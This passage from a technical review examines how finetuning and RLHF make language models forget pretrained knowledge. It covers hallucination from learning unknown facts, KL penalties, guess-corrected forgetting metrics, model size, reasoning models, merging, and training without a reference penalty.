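| MaybeKnown | 98.4 | 97.5 | 69.9 | 68.2 |
| Unknown | 95.6 | 55.8 | 52.9 | 36.6 |

Learning unknown facts cut accuracy on the best-known facts by 40 points, but only in long runs. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so at the early stopping point it had picked up few of them and they had done little harm. Across different mixtures of known and unknown examples, a simple formula predicted test accuracy well:

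accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and u is the same for unknown examples. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them should cost about 4.2 points. The actual drop between early stopping and 50 epochs was from 43.0% to 38.8%. Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" removed this drop. The model then answered a little over half the test questions and got 61.8% of those right at both stages.

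Learning unknown facts also reduced accuracy on types of question absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give answers that its knowledge does not support. If so, a habit of guessing would be suppressing the old facts, which might still be recoverable.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found evidence for a different cause. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model which country each invented place was in. The places had either realistic names, such as Bergadena, or random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. If a habit of guessing caused the drop in accuracy on real places, both kinds of name should produce it equally. But with a million new facts, accuracy fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. With 10,000 facts, mixing random characters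 into the names gave intermediate results, and the drop grew steadily as the model's representations of the invented and real places became more similar.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that looks up answers by the representation of the subject. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for every other subject in proportion to how much its representation overlaps with Bergadena's. The overlap is large for Milan and very small for a random code. This account predicts which facts will be affected but not whether they are gone, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the errors may be failures of recall. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable in unrelated contexts, which resembles the reversible shift that Palit and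 colleagues found.

### A KL penalty against false answers

Kaplan and colleagues then tested whether regularisation could prevent the damage. They finetuned the Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Ordinary finetuning lowered accuracy on other well-known facts by about 15 points from its peak, to 78%. They also tried a KL penalty that kept the model's predictions close to those of a copy trained for one epoch on known facts alone. This limited the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. L2 penalties, EWC, LoRA and weight decay left accuracy between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for the KL penalty. At least for this kind of forgetting, limiting changes in predictions worked much better than limiting changes in parameters.

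They repeated the experiment with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an instruction-tuning dataset, using the same penalty settings. "Attention only" means training the layers that pass information between words and freezing the rest.

| Training | AlpacaEval preference (%) | Known facts answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8 | 82.0 |
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 50.5 | 79.5 |
| With the KL penalty | 52.3 | 85.2 |
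| Attention only | 47.2 | 86.0 |

At this setting, the KL penalty improved factual recall without weakening instruction-following. Freezing parameters retained slightly more facts but improved instruction-following less. The researchers measured the AlpacaEval column after four epochs and the factual accuracy column at the end of training. The factual questions also covered material similar to the training examples, where a penalty on those examples is most likely to help. InstructGPT's KL penalty had to protect reading comprehension and translation, which were much further from its training prompts.

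### How superficial is alignment?

These results bear on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that finetuning mostly teaches a model what format to use with people. If so, a base model should behave like an assistant when given a suitable prompt, and most forgetting should be suppression rather than loss. Askell and colleagues got helpful behaviour from a prompt alone, which shows that the abilities were present before finetuning but not whether finetuning would damage them.

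Gekhman and colleagues note that the slow learning of unknown facts supports the hypothesis, but their table also contains evidence against its strongest form. Models trained on HighlyKnown examples and models trained on MaybeKnown examples learned the same question-and-answer format from the same number of examples. Yet the models trained on MaybeKnown examples answered 69.9% of MaybeKnown test questions correctly, compared with 60.1% for those trained on HighlyKnown examples. Format cannot explain this difference. The training examples affected how well the models could use knowledge they already had, and a poor choice of data can presumably make that worse. Lambert's objection that long reinforcement learning teaches models to reason is a separate reason to doubt the hypothesis, since it concerns skills rather than facts.

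### Does familiarity protect knowledge?

If finetuning mostly uses what pretraining stored, knowledge established in pretraining might be harder to lose. Feng and colleagues found that models forget less of their finetuning data when they have seen some of it in pretraining, which fits this idea. Their proposed explanation uses a simplified linear network in which some features serve several tasks and others are useful only for the target data, such as instructions. A network that never sees instructions in pretraining does not form the specialised features, and in this model a feature that starts at zero stays there during later training. The network therefore has to learn the instructions by altering shared features, which the next round of finetuning overwrites.

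A little early exposure can prevent this. If a specialised feature has strength s in the target data, and those data make up a share p of pretraining, its effective strength is p × s. With s = 10 and p = 5%, the effective strength is 0.5. The network forms the feature if its effective strength exceeds the minimum the network can learn in the time available. Later finetuning on unrelated data doesn't use the feature, so the feature doesn't change. The experiments measured loss on held-out text, which rises whether knowledge is erased or suppressed, so they do not show whether early exposure prevents erasure or suppression.

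They also deliberately added the target data to pretraining, so they did not test whether a model keeps the facts it happens to know best. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that knowing a fact well gives limited protection against losing it. When they trained their model only on unknown facts for 50 epochs, accuracy fell by 42% of its earlier value on HighlyKnown questions and by 31% on MaybeKnown ones.

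## What released models show

Most controlled experiments use small models or narrow tasks, so they don't show how much knowledge widely used models have lost. For many open models, developers release both the base and finetuned versions, so anyone can run the same test on both. The difference in scores reflects all the training between the two versions. It cannot show how much knowledge a larger β or more replay would have preserved, because the developer changed the data, training method and length of training together and may have only partly described them.

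The base model may also have been partly prepared for alignment. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes an extra stage of pretraining on long documents, code repositories and synthetic examples of AI agents carrying out tasks. A model that has already learned from such examples may change less in alignment finetuning, so using it as the baseline could understate the total effect.

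### Why averages hide losses

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compares nearly 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public multiple-choice benchmarks, divided into close to 100 subjects.

"Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale" compares a model's answers before and after training question by question, instead of comparing average scores as is usual. If finetuning makes a model lose ten correct answers and gain ten others, its average stays the same, but knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another. The paper counts a right-to-wrong change as forgetting and a wrong-to-right change as a gain, which it calls backward transfer. The change in accuracy is the gains minus the losses.

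On liberal arts subjects such as history and law, instruction tuning turned 5.3% of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model's answers from right to wrong and 5.6% from wrong to right, after a correction for guessing. These changes nearly cancel, so the average would have shown only a slight improvement. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that neither count shows whether the model's knowledge changed or only its ability to produce the answer.

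### Correcting for guesses

On a multiple-choice test, a model can lose a lucky guess without forgetting anything. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. Each lucky guess then comes with k − 1 wrong ones on average, so a model with accuracy a has

lucky guesses = (1 − a)/(k − 1).

A lucky guess looks like forgetting if the finetuned model gets the same question wrong. Treating the two events as independent, they estimate the share of right-to-wrong changes that come from chance as

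(1 − a_before)/(k − 1) · (1 − a_after).

They subtract this from the observed losses and treat any negative result as zero. The estimate for gains is the same.

Harmon and colleagues give the example of a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on questions with four options. The 20% of answers that were wrong beforehand imply that another 20/3, or 6.7%, were lucky guesses, so the model knew 73.3% of the answers. Multiplying 6.7% by the later error rate of 30% gives 2%, which is subtracted from the share of answers that went from right to wrong. If that share is 10%, the corrected loss is 8%. They put it at about 6%, which does not follow from their formula. The uncorrected 10% is also the smallest loss that fits the two scores, since a model could also reach 70% by losing 15% and gaining 5%.

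The formula probably subtracts too little for chance. It assumes that the finetuned model gets the questions the original model guessed correctly wrong at its overall rate of 30%, but a model that still doesn't know those answers would guess wrong 75% of the time. In the example, chance would then account for 5 points instead of 2. If a model learned and forgot nothing, knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score 70% before and after finetuning, but new guesses would turn 7.5% of its answers from right to wrong. The formula would subtract 3 points, leaving 4.5 points of apparent forgetting.

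Real models tend to repeat their guesses, which makes this error smaller. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, provides a rough check, because Harmon and colleagues suspect that its last round of training hardly changed it. It lost 1.3% of its answers and gained 1.4%. Chance may matter more when the two models receive different prompts, as the base and finetuned models did in this study.

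### Instruction tuning at four sizes

The finetuned models had to reason step by step and end with the letter of the answer they chose. The base models got solved examples to teach them the format. The table shows how instruction tuning changed Qwen 2.5 in six of the eight categories. Each cell gives the percentage of answers lost, then the percentage gained, both corrected for guessing.

| Category | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
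|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge/QA | 6.8 / 13.3 | 15.0 / 7.5 | 23.4 / 5.1 | 15.3 / 7.7 |
| Culture | 11.7 / 7.9 | 16.5 / 5.2 | 14.0 / 5.3 | 15.2 / 3.0 |
| Logic | 10.9 / 10.2 | 8.4 / 14.6 | 5.5 / 13.3 | 4.6 / 9.0 |
| Mathematics | 7.7 / 18.9 | 4.2 / 19.0 | 6.2 / 17.8 | 4.5 / 15.9 |
| Liberal arts | 8.7 / 7.2 | 6.6 / 5.7 | 5.3 / 5.6 | 5.3 / 4.6 |
| Science and technology | 6.5 / 11.4 | 5.4 / 11.9 | 4.5 / 10.4 | 4.4 / 9.5 |
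| Published total | 8.5 / 10.5 | 8.2 / 11.0 | 8.0 / 8.9 | 6.7 / 8.2 |

Mathematics improved at every size, and logic at every size but the smallest. Llama 3.1 8B shows a similar pattern, gaining 19.3% of answers in mathematics and 17.0% in logic while losing 25.3% in Culture and 20.6% in Knowledge/QA.

The mathematics gains of 16% to 19% over base models probably overstate how much finetuning improves mathematics. Seven of the nine mathematics tests come from MMLU, where the base models answered without writing out any reasoning. The finetuned models reasoned first, which helps with calculations whether or not finetuning has taught them any mathematics. Starting from an instruction-tuned model gives a fairer comparison because both versions reason before answering. OpenThinker2, made by training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct on reasoning examples, gained 10.1% of the mathematics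 answers and lost 1.0%, so finetuning can still produce a real improvement.

### Do larger models forget less?

Harmon and colleagues conclude that forgetting from instruction tuning tends to decrease with model size. In the table, the total loss falls from 8.5% to 6.7%, and the loss in logic falls by more than half. But the loss in Knowledge/QA more than triples between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and at 32 billion it is still more than double the loss at 3 billion. Culture has no clear trend. A plain average of all eight categories gives losses of 8.5%, 8.8%, 9.0% and 7.7% as size increases, so the steady fall in the published total seems to depend on how the categories are weighted.

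Larger base models have more correct answers to lose, but this does not explain the rise in Knowledge/QA losses. After instruction tuning, the 3-billion-parameter model lost 14% of its base model's correct answers, the 7-billion one 26%, the 14-billion one 30% and the 32-billion one 22%. In logic, the share lost fell from 30% for the smallest model to 6% for the largest. Between 3 and 32 billion parameters, the losses of the coding versions of Qwen 2.5 also rose in Knowledge/QA, from 12.6% to 17.6%, and fell in logic, from 17.2% to 5.8%.

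These results are less relevant to factual knowledge than the category names suggest. Knowledge/QA consists of two MMLU subjects, a reading comprehension test and a test of counting objects in a list. Culture consists of recommending films and judging statements about sport. With so few tests, a problem with one of them could account for much of the 23.4% loss at 14 billion parameters. Harmon and colleagues also grouped together tests that showed similar patterns of forgetting, which makes the categories look more distinct.

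Liberal arts and science are better measures of factual knowledge because together they cover 43 MMLU subjects, from European history to anatomy. Larger models lose less in these categories, although nearly all the improvement comes between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Science gains outweigh losses at every size, while liberal arts gains and losses roughly cancel out. The results therefore support a modest benefit from size for facts of the kind MMLU tests.

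In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that RLHF severely lowered small models' scores on standard language tests. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no solved examples and did about as well as before when it did. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models and training methods are so different from today's. Even then, large models could lose ability, as InstructGPT's largest model, with 175 billion parameters, lost almost 18 points on SQuADv2 when trained without replay.

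Other studies disagree about whether forgetting increases with model size. Harmon and colleagues cite one that found less forgetting in larger pretrained networks of up to about 100 million parameters, and another that found more forgetting as language models grew from 1 to 7 billion. In Hu and colleagues' newer comparison of released Gemma models, alignment finetuning lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by 2.6 points at 12 billion parameters and 1.6 points at 27 billion, and worsened calibration. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Developers may also use different data and settings for different sizes, so none of the comparisons of released models isolates the effect of size.

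### Training models to reason

Many developers now train models on long written reasoning, using supervised examples, reinforcement learning or both. Some start from a base model and others from an instruction-tuned one. The table gives the overall losses and gains for selected models, with two instruction-tuned models for comparison.

| Model | Starting point | Lost (%) | Gained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
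| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B base | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | Llama 3.1 8B base | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | Qwen 2.5 32B base | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen 2.5 32B base | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B Instruct | Qwen 2.5 Math 7B base | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| s1.1 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| s1.1 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| OpenThinker2 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 2.9 | 5.3 |
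| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 17.7 | 6.7 |

The first four rows contain two pairs of models, each pair sharing a base model. In both pairs, the reasoning model lost slightly less than the instruction-tuned one and gained more, mostly in mathematics and logic. The Llama reasoning model, for example, gained 35.0% of the mathematics answers, compared with 19.3% for Llama 3.1 Instruct. But it lost more in Culture, 29.0% compared with 25.3%.

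The s1.1 models were trained on little reasoning data and changed little. With more data, the results depended heavily on what the data covered. OpenThinker2 was trained on a broad mixture and lost few correct answers. Nemotron Code Reasoning was trained on code and lost many, but Harmon and colleagues found that it often put its answer inside a Python program, where the scoring software could miss it. Some code-trained models also refused to give a letter when the options were numbers. The large loss in Qwen 2.5 Math Instruct had a similar cause, since the model often ignored the instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages. These failures matter to users but are poor evidence that a model has forgotten facts.

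Multiple-choice tests can also make forgetting look smaller than it is. In Chen and colleagues' medical finetuning experiment, free-answer scores dropped sharply while multiple-choice scores barely changed. Multiple-choice tests also don't measure the variety of a model's writing, which Hu and colleagues partly restored by averaging.

### Merging released models

Harmon and colleagues also averaged the parameters of released models with those of their starting points. The results ranged from a small success to a complete failure.

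The successful case mixed Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct with OpenThinker-7B, a reasoning model trained from it. Corrected for guessing, the instruction-tuned model scored 66.1% on the MMLU questions tested, and OpenThinker scored 60.0%. A mixture that was four fifths instruction-tuned model, according to the paper's formula, scored 67.3%. Compared with OpenThinker, 6.6% of all answers went from right to wrong, equal to about 11% of OpenThinker's corrected score, while 12.1% went from wrong to right.

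The same recipe made OpenThinker3-7B, a later model in the series, much worse. In two mixtures, 28% and 33% of all answers went from right to wrong, which is about 44% and 50% of the answers OpenThinker3 had gotten right. At most 4% went from wrong to right. The mixed models often repeated words or phrases and never gave a final answer. Mixtures involving a Qwen coding model scored from about the same as that model to almost 8 points lower.

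Harmon and colleagues suspect that finetuning had moved these parameters further than in most research on merging. If so, weighted averages of the two models may perform badly on both the old and the new tasks, because the loss no longer follows the simple curve that makes averaging work when parameters have moved only a short distance. They tried only a few mixtures of three pairs of models, so another mixing weight might work better. Still, the failures show that a developer cannot assume that merging two related models will keep the strengths of both.

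### From a controlled β to a fixed one

The test results do not reveal which β produced a model, but some developers publish their settings. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used the controller described earlier, which adjusts β to reach a target KL. At each step, it calculated the relative error

e = (current KL − target KL)/target KL,

limited e to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and multiplied β by 1 + 0.1e.

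Suppose the target is 10. If the current KL is 11, e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. If the KL is 15, e would be 0.5, but the limit caps it at 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that rate β doubles in about 35 steps, which pulls the model back gradually.

Lambert notes that the original 2017 version of PPO already included a similar option, which doubled or halved β to keep the KL near a target. With a controller, developers don't have to find a suitable β for each reward model, because it adapts to the scale of the scores. But they still have to choose the target, and two runs that reach the same KL may retain different amounts of knowledge about French or history.

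Most developers later chose a small fixed β. InstructGPT's default was 0.02, and the released Zephyr-7B-β used 0.1 in DPO. Lambert gives 0.05 as the current setting in open-instruct, an open-source training library, and reports that a rewrite of TRL, another widely used library, removed its adaptive controller. These values don't show which recipe regularises most strongly, because they apply to different reward scales and training methods.

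### Training without a reference penalty

Some recent recipes have no KL penalty towards a reference model. *GLM-5* removes it from reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and code problems "to accelerate RL improvement". *Kimi K3* (July 2026) describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose post-training also emphasises reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that the model's recipe has no KL penalty either.

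*TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a smaller open project, gives a more specific reason for setting β to 0. The team trained Qwen models to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal, and their runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward overall, so they removed it. They don't report the size of either effect or the penalty weights they tried, so their results don't show how much reward is lost for a given gain in stability.

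Other changes, such as generating 32 attempts at each task instead of 8, made training more stable. Long tasks contributed to the instability, which grew after about ten turns of issuing a command and reading the result and did not appear in early experiments with fewer than five turns.

Another cause was a mismatch between the copy of the model that generates responses and the copy used to calculate parameter updates. The two copies run in different programs, and small numerical differences can make them assign different probabilities to the same word. In TMax, training also continued while the model was still working on tasks, so the copy that generated a response could be several updates behind. If the two copies differ too much, training is no longer on-policy.

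Developers now often deal with this by ignoring the words on which the copies disagree most. GLM-5's rule drops a word if one copy gives it more than twice the probability that the other does, while TMax's rule drops it if the two probabilities differ by more than 0.1. If the copies give a word probabilities of 0.001 and 0.004, GLM-5's rule drops it because the ratio is 4, but TMax's rule keeps it because the difference is only 0.003. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, GLM-5's rule keeps the word, but TMax's rule drops it because the difference is 0.2.

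The GLM-5 report uses the symbol β for the limit on this ratio and sets it to 2. This value is not comparable with InstructGPT's 0.02, which is a KL weight. The ratio limit keeps each update close to the model that generated the training data, but that model also changes during training. Many small updates can thus move the model far from its starting point without exceeding the limit. A KL penalty towards a frozen reference model would resist that movement.

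### Repairing the model afterwards

Removing the penalty did not remove the problem of forgetting. The GLM-5 report states that training for one goal after another can gradually degrade abilities the model gained earlier. The developers therefore added a final stage of on-policy distillation. The model generates responses to prompts from earlier stages, and saved copies from the ends of those stages act as its teachers. For each word, the training signal is

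log(teacher's probability / model's probability).

If a teacher gives a word a probability of 0.6 and the model gives it 0.3, the signal is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the word more probable. If the teacher's probability is 0.1 and the model's is 0.4, the signal is about −1.39, and training makes the word less probable. The average of this signal over the model's own responses is the negative KL divergence from model to teacher. The final stage therefore minimises the same kind of KL that the developers had removed from the reasoning stage, but with several earlier models as references and no separate reward.

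This arrangement lets the model change freely first and repairs some of the damage later. Thinking Machines used a similar method to recover instruction-following after training on company documents. But GLM-5's teachers are finetuned models, and the distillation prompts come from the reinforcement learning stages. If instruction tuning had already weakened the model's recall of a fact, the teachers would have the same weakness. The distillation also might not restore an ability that a later stage had damaged if none of the prompts tested it.

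### What the published results leave unmeasured

The available reports give more information about the drawbacks of a KL penalty than about what it preserves. GLM-5's descriptions of the reasoning and distillation stages include no scores with and without the KL penalty, or before and after the repair. An open-instruct run that Lambert presents as healthy trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model with β = 0 for about a million episodes. The reward rose during the run, while the KL from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. However, KL alone does not reliably show what a model has forgotten, as the comparisons of supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning showed.

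Ivison and colleagues tested their 9-billion-parameter model on tasks outside its training. Its score rose from 44.0% to 53.5% on SWE-Bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, and from 73.3% to 91.1% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning without a penalty therefore did not make the model worse at every task outside its training. But the model could use the terminal in both tests, so better use of its tools may explain part of the improvement.

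Neither test measures factual recall, translation, calibration or variety. The starting model had already been extensively finetuned, so much of any loss of pretraining knowledge may have happened before this project began. On-policy training with checkable rewards may have limited further losses even at β = 0, but Ivison and colleagues did not test this. They give no SWE-Bench or AIME scores for the runs with a penalty, so their comparison covers only reward and stability.
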